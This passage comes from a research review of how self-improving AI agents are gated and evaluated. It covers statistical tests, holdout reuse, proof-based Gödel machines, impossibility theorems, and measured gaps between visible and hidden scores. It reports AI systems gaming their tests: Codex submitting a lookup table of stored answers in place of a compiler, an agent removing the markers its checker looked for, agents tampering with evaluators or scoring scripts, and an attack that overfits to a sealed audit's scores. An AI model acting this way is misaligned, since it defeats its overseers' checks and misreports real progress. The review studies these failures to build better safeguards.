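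No test can remove this problem entirely. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a test limited to 512 observations would detect a gain of 0.10 when each observation is either +1 or −1. At the 5% level, their betting test would detect it 28.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best possible test. At the stricter level used for the tenth attempt, these figures fall to 4.6% and 14.6%. A mixture of bets that included smaller ones, meant to detect weak effects, did worse than the original test at both levels.

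A permanent error budget can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if successive tests get shrinking shares of the budget, and each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence (in a sense they define), then the expected number of accepted changes in an endless run is finite. Their upper bound on that number is far too large to predict when the agent would stop. Making later tests larger might avoid the problem, but they would require increasing resources.

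### How reuse wears out a test set

The theorem requires that a useless candidate have only a small chance of passing, even given what the agent has learned. Testing each attempt on new tasks would ensure this, but tasks with known answers are scarce, so developers reuse them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the danger with pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin toss, and set half of the examples aside as a held-out test. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and let the 500 strongest vote on each label. This classifier got more than 63% right on the held-out half, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples. Its score was inflated because the analyst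 had selected attributes that happened to correlate slightly with the held-out labels.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. If the training score and the held-out score are close, it returns only the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one unit from a limited budget. The number of checks a test set can support then grows exponentially with the set's size, provided the analyst overfits rarely enough. With Thresholdout, the classifier built on noise no longer appeared to beat chance by more than 4 points, the method's tolerance.

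A gate that outputs only "accept" or "reject" also reveals little if it rarely accepts. After 40 verdicts with at most two acceptances, there are only $1 + 40 + 780 = 821$ possible records of verdicts, so under any strategy the agent's next candidate is one of at most 821. The feedback therefore multiplies the chance of passing by luck by at most 821. To keep that chance below 5%, the designer can set the test's significance level to 0.006%. If the agent sees exact scores, the number of possible records is far too large for this kind of limit to be useful.

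The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt devised in 2015 for machine learning competitions, is a compromise for designers who want to publish scores. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This prevents an agent from building up a lead from many tiny, lucky gains.

Mittal and Gupta attacked a sealed audit in this way. Their attacker could submit 8,000 model updates and saw only its scores on a panel of 200 test tasks, not the tasks themselves. Its log loss appeared to improve by 3.24 more than it did on fresh tasks. Their bound on unearned reward gave a threshold of 1.64, which the attacker exceeded in all 20 repetitions. The threshold matches the bound for 8,000 models chosen in advance, but the attacker chose each update based on earlier scores, so it could have reached many more models.

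The attack succeeded every time with panels of up to 800 tasks and never with 3,200 or more. Using the Ladder, rounding the scores, or releasing a single score at the end each reduced the gap to zero on the small panel. Drawing a fresh random sample from the panel for each score left a gap of 1.37, which is under the threshold but still over 40% of the original gap. These results come from one kind of attack, and rounding can also keep the agent from seeing small real gains.

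The weakness of fresh samples matters for the image classifier because Wu and colleagues drew its test images at random from one fixed pool. They prove that new draws keep the test valid even when images reappear, but only as a test of accuracy on that pool. An agent that gradually learns the pool could pass without getting better at recognising other images.

Giving an agent access to the tasks themselves is worse than giving it access to scores. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 tasks, its log loss improved by 2.39 on those tasks but worsened by 1.50 on fresh ones. An agent rewarded for progress on that panel would have earned a large reward even though it had become worse at new tasks.

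### Gains on failures and losses on successes

Self-modifying agents often look for changes by studying their failures, so a change may fix those failures and break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, build their gate around this risk. (A harness is another name for an agent's scaffold.) Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate and $L$ the overall gain from the tasks it failed. If performance on the tasks it solved changes by at most $D$ on average, in either direction, then

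$$\text{true gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

An agent that fails 40% of its tasks might find a repair with $L$ equal to 5 points. If $D$ is also 5 points, the losses on the other 60% of tasks are at most $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ points, so the net gain is at least 2 points. The gate estimates these quantities from a sample and accepts the repair only if the net gain is still positive after allowing for estimation error. As in Statistical Gödel Machines, the error risks of separate decisions add up. If their sum is small, the gains guaranteed at each acceptance accumulate over the run.

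The rule stops working for very good agents. An agent that fails only 4% of its tasks can gain at most 4 points by repairing all its failures, but with the same $D$ the rule subtracts 4.8 points for possible losses, so it would reject even a perfect candidate. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the candidate's own estimated losses instead of the largest loss allowed, which lets the agent keep improving past this point. Testing still takes more runs as the agent approaches a perfect score. Under any reliable rule, their lower bound on the worst-case number of candidate runs doubles when the remaining gap halves.

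In one test, agents modified their harness for data-science programming problems. The gate used 48 tasks for each decision and approved only two of 288 proposed modifications. Repeated runs on other tasks later suggested that about a third of the modifications had met the target. That figure is uncertain, and the target allowed such large changes on solved tasks that a modification could meet it without an overall gain. One rejected modification held up under closer study, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the tasks used for the check. The gate's estimate of its repairs had been 14.6 points, but the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8, below the required 5.

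### An agent that tests its own weight changes

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less formal acceptance test for an agent that edits its own weights. In a text simulation, a 27-billion-parameter language model carries out household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. During breaks between stretches of work, which the paper calls nights, the model studies its records and writes a change to its weights. It then runs the old and new versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. The system treats any difference within two standard errors as noise.

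A useless edit has about a 2% chance of beating this limit in one test. In 13 independent tests of useless edits, the number of tests the agent ran on its most successful night, the chance of at least one beating it would be about 26%. The agent therefore has to confirm a promising edit on 256 tasks from a reserve of 300 that it cannot use for practice. It gets one confirmation a night.

The agent kept one edit in four nights. It had noticed that many of its replies hit the length limit before reaching an action, so it changed one part of one layer to make them shorter. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points in the confirmation test. On held-out tasks with 48 seeds each, it fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. On the fourth night, the agent completed more tasks during practice, but results on the reserved tasks did not confirm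 the increase, so it withdrew that night's edit.

The large held-out test is good evidence that the one edit helped, but weak evidence for the "continual self-improvement" that Fan and colleagues claim, since the other three nights added nothing. The gate would also become less reliable over many nights because it has no error budget for the whole run and any two confirmations share at least 212 tasks.

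To pass the gate, a change must also clearly reduce wasted steps, but it only has to avoid a clear drop in completed tasks. In the held-out test, 15.5% of paired attempts went from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. At those rates, a test on 256 tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the gate could treat a 6-point fall in completed tasks as noise. Wu and colleagues warn that when a rule tolerates small losses, those losses can add up over successive acceptances.

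### What a certificate does not cover

A perfectly run test does not make the score $V$ a better proxy for $U$, and neither does sealing an audit. More tasks and stricter error limits only strengthen the evidence that $V$ has risen. Certifying an average score also doesn't protect against a rare disaster, because a change can slightly improve performance on thousands of ordinary tasks and fail catastrophically on one.

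The certificate applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a change makes a coding agent 5 points better at Python and 5 points worse at Java. If 80% of the test tasks are in Python, the agent gains $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$ points. If 70% of users' tasks are later in Java, the same change lowers its score by 2 points. Cai and colleagues account for such shifts by subtracting a measure of the total change in the task mix from the guaranteed gain, so a moderate shift can cancel a guarantee of a few points.

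Self-modification can cause the shift, because people give harder or different work to a better agent. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, observes that such agents also influence the data and evaluators that most statistical guarantees depend on. Sengupta's system lets an agent change only a small adapter and the software around a fixed model, and it tests each change against a fixed error budget. With the strongest of four models, the full system solved 34 of 52 coding tasks, compared with 29 for a control. Even if the full system solved every task that the control solved, its five additional wins would give a one-sided p-value of 3.1%, which is too high to pass a first attempt at 2.5%. According to Wu and colleagues, it has not been proved that these tests can be combined safely while the agent changes its own data.

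Wu and colleagues point out that starting a new error budget for each period does not solve the problem either. The designers still have to show that the test tasks resemble the agent's current work.

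## Proofs of benefit and the limits of any automatic gate

A statistical gate always carries some risk of a false acceptance, and its evidence comes only from the tasks used for testing. The strictest kind of gate accepts a change only with a mathematical proof that it helps. A proof can cover untested situations, including everything the agent will do after the change.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent with such a gate. The agent runs two programs in parallel. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a rewrite of the agent's code together with a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

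Every proof starts from axioms that the designer writes in a formal language and stores in the agent. They cover:

- how each instruction changes the hardware's memory
- the agent's own initial code
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions
- the rewards and costs of events and actions
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
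- the *utility function*, which states the overall goal

A typical utility function is the expected sum of rewards from the present time $t$ to the end of the agent's life at time $T$:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\big[r(t) + r(t+1) + \dots + r(T)\big]$$

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. A program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has read in the agent's memory, so it cannot add an invalid step. The agent makes a rewrite once a proof reaches the *target theorem*:

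$$u(\text{make the rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is})$$

An agent that keeps its current code continues searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose an agent has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Its axioms imply that in 10 hours the searcher will find a rewrite worth 15 points an hour. Waiting is then worth $10 \times 10 + 90 \times 15 = 1{,}450$ points. A rewrite that earns 12 points an hour but deletes the searcher is worth only 1,200, so the agent cannot prove the target theorem for it. A rewrite that earns 12 points an hour and keeps the searcher running is worth $10 \times 12 + 90 \times 15 = 1{,}470$, so the agent can accept it.

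Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes this gate "globally optimal". He means that making it now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would produce later. A better rewrite may still exist that the searcher would never find or could never prove useful.

The agent only has to prove which of these totals is larger, not calculate them. If an edit makes part of the searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to make, a proof that making it gives the larger total may be short.

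Finding the first proof could still take a very long time. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time equal to the program's initial probability, which falls exponentially with length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 12 instructions has a probability of $10^{-12}$. If the program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about $10^{15}$ steps, or 12 days at a billion steps per second. With a program of 15 instructions that needs the same number of steps, the search would take about 32 years. Schmidhuber points out that the slowdown from dividing time this way doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, and that the agent can reduce it by proving that a faster searcher is worthwhile, though it has to find that proof at the original speed.

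The target theorem also covers a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement. Systems that choose parents by benchmark score therefore use a proxy for part of what a Gödel machine would have to prove.

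### What the proof depends on

A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is useful by its current utility function. It therefore cannot switch to one that gives huge rewards for nothing. The realistic chess agent of Everitt and colleagues also avoids such a switch, but both agents keep a bad goal if they start with one.

If its axioms describe the doormat sensor correctly, a Gödel machine in the delivery robot's place could prove that rewriting itself to throw the parcel instead of carrying it would raise its utility. This proof would be valid even though the parcel would break. Schmidhuber himself mentions a more extreme case, in which an agent that earns the most by repeating one rewarding action as fast as possible may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

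The gate doesn't prevent evaluator tampering either. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits, which only outside input can change, are both 1. If the axioms also imply that the agent can make a sensor send that input all day, the agent can prove that doing so would increase its reward, even though its utility function and axioms stay the same.

A valid proof can also reach a wrong conclusion if its axioms are false, for example because they leave out that the motor overheats at the new speed. Contradictory axioms are worse, because they let the agent prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent.

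Suitable axioms would be hard to write for an agent that works for people. A Gödel machine can use test results, since it can record its observations in a proof. But to prove from 70 successes in 100 tests that future users will benefit, it needs an axiom about how users' tasks arise, and an error in that axiom has the same effect as an unrepresentative test.

Even with perfect axioms, the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. That is true of people who insist on proof, but engineers adopt many useful changes based on tests alone.

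### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Proof-based agents have a further difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose a coding agent releases a patch only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that the patch is safe. It could hand its work over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses $T$. The agent can prove that the successor will release only patches with a safety proof in $T$. To conclude that those patches really are safe, it needs a general principle:

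$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } X, \text{ then } X \text{ is true.}$$

An agent that reasons in $T$ cannot have this principle, although it looks harmless. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$", then $T$ also proves $X$. If $T$ contained the principle for every $X$, it would therefore prove every statement, including that a patch that deletes users' files is safe.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "if $T$ proves $L$, then $X$".

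1. If $T$ proves $L$, it can check that proof, so it also proves "$T$ proves $L$". Together with $L$, this gives a proof of $X$. All of this reasoning fits inside $T$, so $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $X$".
2. Suppose $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$". Joining the two statements gives "if $T$ proves $L$, then $X$".
3. That statement is $L$. So $T$ has proved $L$, and by checking the proof it gets "$T$ proves $L$". With the statement from step 2, it follows that $T$ proves $X$.

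The agent could avoid the principle by checking each of the successor's proofs as it appears, but then it would not have handed over the work. Nor can it predict a smarter successor's actions in detail. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a report by Fallenstein and Soares, an agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, which requires the principle.

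The obstacle appears to affect the Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. The machine then has to infer that a later version's change will help from the fact that the later version will have a proof that it helps. It can avoid this step when the benefit is immediate, such as when it stops a long set-up phase to start a simple rewarding action.

An agent that assumes its successors are trustworthy can go wrong in another way. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

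Some approaches partly avoid the obstacle. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation then loses some deductive power, and eventually none is left. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid this decline. Each is an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Oddly, the first agent in one of these sequences can prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The paper also suggests restricting which parts of its code an agent may rewrite.

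Others have changed the logic or lowered the standard. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like $L$, and offers two weaker logics that stay consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Embedded Agency* (2019) noted that the results at that time covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as agents that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

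The obstacle arises only when a gate relies on what the successor will prove. A gate that measures the successor's performance avoids it but is subject to statistical error. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They study such agents because they consider proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

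### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always finishes with "accept" or "reject" can accept all real improvements and nothing else. This holds even if the gate doesn't require a proof of benefit.

Their model uses a very simple measure of true benefit. A program scores 1 if, on one fixed input, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The incumbent stops and outputs 0, so a candidate is a real improvement exactly when it outputs 1. Now take a candidate that works as follows:

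1. Run the gate on the incumbent and on this candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

| Gate's verdict | Candidate's output | True score | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a useless change |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

The gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation, shows that a program can use its own complete code in this way. The candidate always finishes because the gate always finishes.

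The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as an agent's average reward in an environment, as long as one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, and they claim no new mathematical techniques. Rice showed that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program, which rules out a perfect gate. Moser and colleagues also construct, for any given gate, a program that defeats the gate by consulting it.

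They extend the argument to an easier task. The gate receives a list of proposals, and possibly the code that generates the list, and only has to return one real improvement if there is one, rather than judge every candidate. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and the rest are copies of the incumbent. If the gate picks the first, it has picked a useless change. If it picks a copy or reports that there is no improvement, it has missed the first proposal, which then outputs 1 and is a real improvement.

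### Randomness, secrecy and human judgement

No gate that tosses coins and always finishes can accept every real improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and everything else with a probability of at most 1/3, even though a candidate cannot know such a gate's verdict in advance. Suppose a gate with these error rates tosses three coins. An ordinary program could run it on all eight possible results and accept when at least four of the runs accept. This program would never be wrong and would use no randomness, which the theorem rules out. Moser and colleagues prove that the same conversion works for every such gate that finishes whatever the coins show.

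Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, so secrecy protects against some attackers without restoring the guarantee. This protection weakens when an agent sees verdicts or reviewers' comments, because it can learn from them to predict the gate. Changing the gate over time doesn't restore the guarantee either, because a different candidate defeats each new version.

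These results do not cover gates that consult a person, because the model does not treat a person as a program that always finishes. People do not necessarily judge better, since Wen and colleagues found that an agent can learn to mislead them too. Human judgement helps to the extent that people know something about true benefit that the automatic score misses.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

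Designers can build an exact gate if they limit how long each candidate runs, how many candidates there are and how long the agent may take to generate each one. The gate runs the incumbent and every candidate up to the time limit, then returns the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. It always finishes, returns only higher-scoring candidates, and finds one if the list contains one. But these guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit, and that score is a proxy.

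The candidate that runs the gate now has to finish doing so within 1,000 steps. But the gate spends up to 1,000 steps on this candidate and more on the others, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The gate's rejection is therefore correct by the timed score. Without the limit, the candidate would eventually reach the rejection and output 1, so by the true score the gate has still rejected an improvement.

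The limits can differ between candidates, but the gate must be able to compute them in advance. For an agent that interacts with an environment, Moser and colleagues also require finite sets of actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that the gate can compute as exact fractions. The gate can then add up the rewards from every possible course of events, weighted by probability. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to $10^{20}$ possible courses of events, so in practice a gate would have to test a sample, which introduces some statistical error.

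### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

A gate that measures the timed score exactly can still approve a series of changes that make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues give a general construction, illustrated here with ten tasks. The true score is the number of tasks the agent eventually solves, and the timed score is the number it solves within the time limit.

The first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to count. Each update speeds up one slow solution and replaces another with an immediate wrong answer.

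| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the timed score rises each time. It measures that score correctly, so more trials or a stricter significance level would not help. The candidates don't consult the gate, and no one is trying to deceive it. The agent loses a task it used to solve, but the gate had already counted that task as a failure, so losing it doesn't lower the score.

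At the end, the timed and true scores are both 5. A designer who checked only the final version with unlimited time would find the timed score accurate and could miss that the agent had lost half its ability. Rerunning the first version with the longer limit would produce a score of 10 and reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally testing with a longer one. They do not establish how fast the true score can fall when an agent adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.

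The example assumes that a slow solution is worth as much to users as a fast one. If users give up at the time limit used for scoring, the timed score is the true one and every update is an improvement. Designers therefore can't tell whether such a series of updates helps until they know how long users will wait.

### What the theorems mean for real gates

The impossibility theorems rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, but they don't show that self-improvement is impossible or that any particular gate is bad. Most gates in use already have time limits and a finite number of candidates. The candidate that consults such a gate cannot defeat it on the timed score, though the gradual loss in the ten-task example can still happen.

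Schmidhuber gives a similar answer to Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem concerns infinite domains while a real agent deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. Many useful facts about particular programs are also provable, even though no procedure can settle every case. A designer can restrict an agent to kinds of edits whose effect on the score a program can decide, but this excludes other improvements.

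Designers can also settle for one of the two guarantees, either no false acceptances or no missed improvements. A gate can meet either one trivially, by rejecting every change or accepting every change. A more useful gate, like the one in the Gödel machine, accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that a simple program can check. If the proof system is sound, this gate makes no false acceptances as measured by the formal score, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

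That result may be less serious in practice than it sounds. In the simple model, the gate can miss an improvement only when the incumbent runs forever. Watching such a program cannot show that it will never output 1, and for some of these programs no proof can either. If the incumbent has stopped with a wrong answer, a complete record of the candidate stopping with the right one proves the improvement. With more complicated scores, proofs of improvement may be much harder to find.

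The theorems are more relevant to designs in which the agent can consult the gate or learn to predict its decisions. Moser and colleagues extend their first theorem to systems with several agents, such as one that proposes research and another that reviews it, since a single program can simulate them all. A designer can block the construction by generating candidates without feedback from the gate, but then the agent cannot learn from rejections.

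A real agent can also cheat without running the gate inside its own code, as agent 114 did when it removed the markers that the checking function looked for. The theorems apply equally to a gate that fails on one contrived program in a billion and to one that is wrong about half of all proposals, so they can't be used to estimate how often a gate will fail.

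## How large the gap is in today's self-improving systems

Researchers test how often real gates fail by letting an agent improve itself or its work against one set of tests, then scoring the result on a second set that the agent never saw. The difference between the two scores estimates the gap between $V$ and $U$, although the hidden score is also a proxy, if a better one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the initial gap between visible and hidden test scores from the growth in that gap during optimisation. If an agent starts with 60 points on the visible tests and 50 on the hidden ones, and ends with 90 and 55, the gap has grown from 10 points to 35. Optimisation accounts for 25 of those points, but the agent's hidden score has also risen by 5. A visible score that rises while the hidden score falls is a clearer sign of over-optimisation. The size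 of a gap also depends on the units, so gaps on unrelated benchmarks can't be compared directly.

### Thirty programs with visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for coding agents that build whole programs from a written specification. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines, for a data format parser, to about 110,000 lines, for an operating system kernel. The agent can run a visible suite that tests features one at a time, while a hidden suite tests them in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test combines all three in one query. The reference solutions pass both suites, so every task is solvable.

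Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode were each run inside three search procedures that repeatedly revise a program against the visible tests. Almost all of these combinations came close to full marks on those tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were much lower and varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three procedures.

The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose with every tenfold increase in lines of code, by 27 percentage points according to the text and 28 according to the abstract. The fit is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

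In one run, the task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results, and submitted a program that looked up the stored result for each input. An earlier version from the same run was a real but mediocre compiler.

| Version | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

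The search kept the lookup table because it selected on the visible score. A gate that used the hidden tests would have kept the compiler instead.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, one of the three search procedures, so they have an interest in how these comparisons turn out. However, AIDE selected the lookup table.

### Gaming or incompetence

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", but when they inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had written features that worked alone but could not share information. In one case, which they say was not deliberate, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

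An honest agent can produce the same kind of gap by making mistakes. Suppose each feature works with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and a hidden test passes only if every feature it combines works.

| Chance that a feature works | Visible score | Hidden score, 5 features per test | Gap | Hidden score, 10 features per test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 18 | 60% | 35 |
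| 99% | 99% | 95% | 4 | 90% | 9 |

Although neither agent games anything, the weaker one has the larger gap, and both gaps grow when the tests combine more features. SpecBench shows both trends. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had larger gaps than stronger models, although both groups had similar visible scores.

One experiment helps separate the two explanations by adding combinations to the visible tests, which should close the gap if agents neglect combinations only because nothing rewards them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding combinations helps when an agent can handle them but lacks the incentive, and can widen the gap when they are too hard for it.

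Some of the gap comes from behavior that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues also scored a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without access to SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all its failures were on tests of whether it rejects invalid programs. The project had relied on a standard suite of more than 900 programs that doesn't include such tests.

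The 14.5-point gap probably understates the omission. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the same standard suite, which the compiler passes in full. It passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%, which makes the gap on those tests about 31 points.

### Longer searches against a visible score

An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, measured what happens as an agent keeps optimising. Three models from late 2025 each made 100 rounds of edits to two kinds of program. KernelBench supplied 43 tasks to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. ALE-Bench supplied ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing, each with a few visible test cases and a larger hidden set.

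Zhao and colleagues counted an optimisation as reward hacking when the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. They found that 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were hacks. For KernelBench, they also report an increase from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. They call these two numbers hacking rates in the abstract, but in the results section they describe them as the gap between success on the visible tasks and success on the real ones, which may be why 57.8% is lower than the overall 73.8%.

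The rule counts some honest work as hacking. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%. A real gain that small could be hidden by the variation between two timings, and the rule would count it as a hack. The increase between step 10 and step 100 is stronger evidence than the overall rate, but the agents may have run out of real improvements rather than learned to cheat.

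In some versions of the experiment, the model had to review its own edits and scores for signs of hacking. This helped only sometimes, which gives designers little reason to rely on self-review. On KernelBench, a review after each new best score lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on ALE-Bench the same rule raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%. Random reviews after 15% of steps lowered the KernelBench rate to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower it.

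### A lineage selected on hidden scores

A second team at Weco AI, with many of the same members, found that hacking became rarer during self-improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², which rewrites the code of an agent that optimises other programs. In each round, the current agent works on a set of tasks using visible scores. The system then grades the results on hidden data and accepts a rewrite only if the average grade rises.

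The system proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions on kernel tasks, a type of task not used in the selection. They compared these versions with Weco's own production agent, which human engineers had developed over two years.

| Agent | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Initial version | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85, the last one accepted | 32% |
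| Human-designed agent | 39% |

These rates come from 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a training program, so they correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 pairs. The final agent leads the human-designed one by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is less likely to be chance, but it comes from a single lineage.

This result does not contradict the earlier study, because the two measured different things.

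| | Earlier SpecBench study | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The program that the agent works on | The agent's own code |
| What decides which changes survive | The visible score | The hidden score |
| Steps per test run | Up to 100 | 20 |
| What counts as a hack on kernels | Faster alone, and no faster or broken in training | More than 2% faster alone, and less than half of the gain survives in training or the kernel crashes |

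An agent that works longer on one task to raise its visible score has more chances to find an exploit, but an agent whose ancestors had to do well on hidden data may have developed better habits. Both effects can occur together, so the final version might still hack more if it ran for 100 steps instead of 20. The 32% in one study and the 73.8% in the other are not comparable, because the studies used different rules and models.

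Hidden grading did change which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected, in this run and two others, had beaten the current agent on the visible scores, so a gate that used those scores would have accepted them. The final agent also did at least as well as the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, so its gains went beyond the tasks used for selection.

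Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites reduced the hacking. One candidate is a sentence the system added to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that hidden data will determine the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. The system also added a penalty for suspiciously high scores, but a replay showed that the penalty never changed the agent's choice, so it cannot be the cause.

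The system also changed part of its own evaluation. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, which it seems to be. But the patch can also raise an agent's score without making the agent better at research, and an agent that can fix a scoring script may also be able to weaken one.

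### Tricks that carry over from training

AIDE² did not change its models' weights. When training does change the weights, a trick that earns reward on one task can spread to others. Zhao and colleagues review several studies of this. In 2025, Baker and co-workers showed that models trained by reinforcement learning exploited the programs that ran their tests, and that this behavior transferred between domains. In 2024, Denison and co-workers found that models could progress from simple forms of gaming to severe ones. In a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

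Khalifa and co-workers, also in 2026, reported the finding most relevant to self-modification. They first trained models to imitate worked examples, and cheating in 1% of those examples was enough to cause widespread hacking in later reinforcement learning. An agent that trains on its own accepted solutions would reach that level if one in every hundred solutions its gate accepted was a cheat.

A model may learn to predict its evaluator before it starts to exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests for this on coding tasks. A judge reads the model's reasoning and separately scores whether the model assesses its solution's correctness, predicts what the test will accept, and identifies a way to exploit the difference. Asking the model direct questions provides a second measure. In this setting, visible hacking appeared only in models whose answers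 to such questions also showed a measurable signal.

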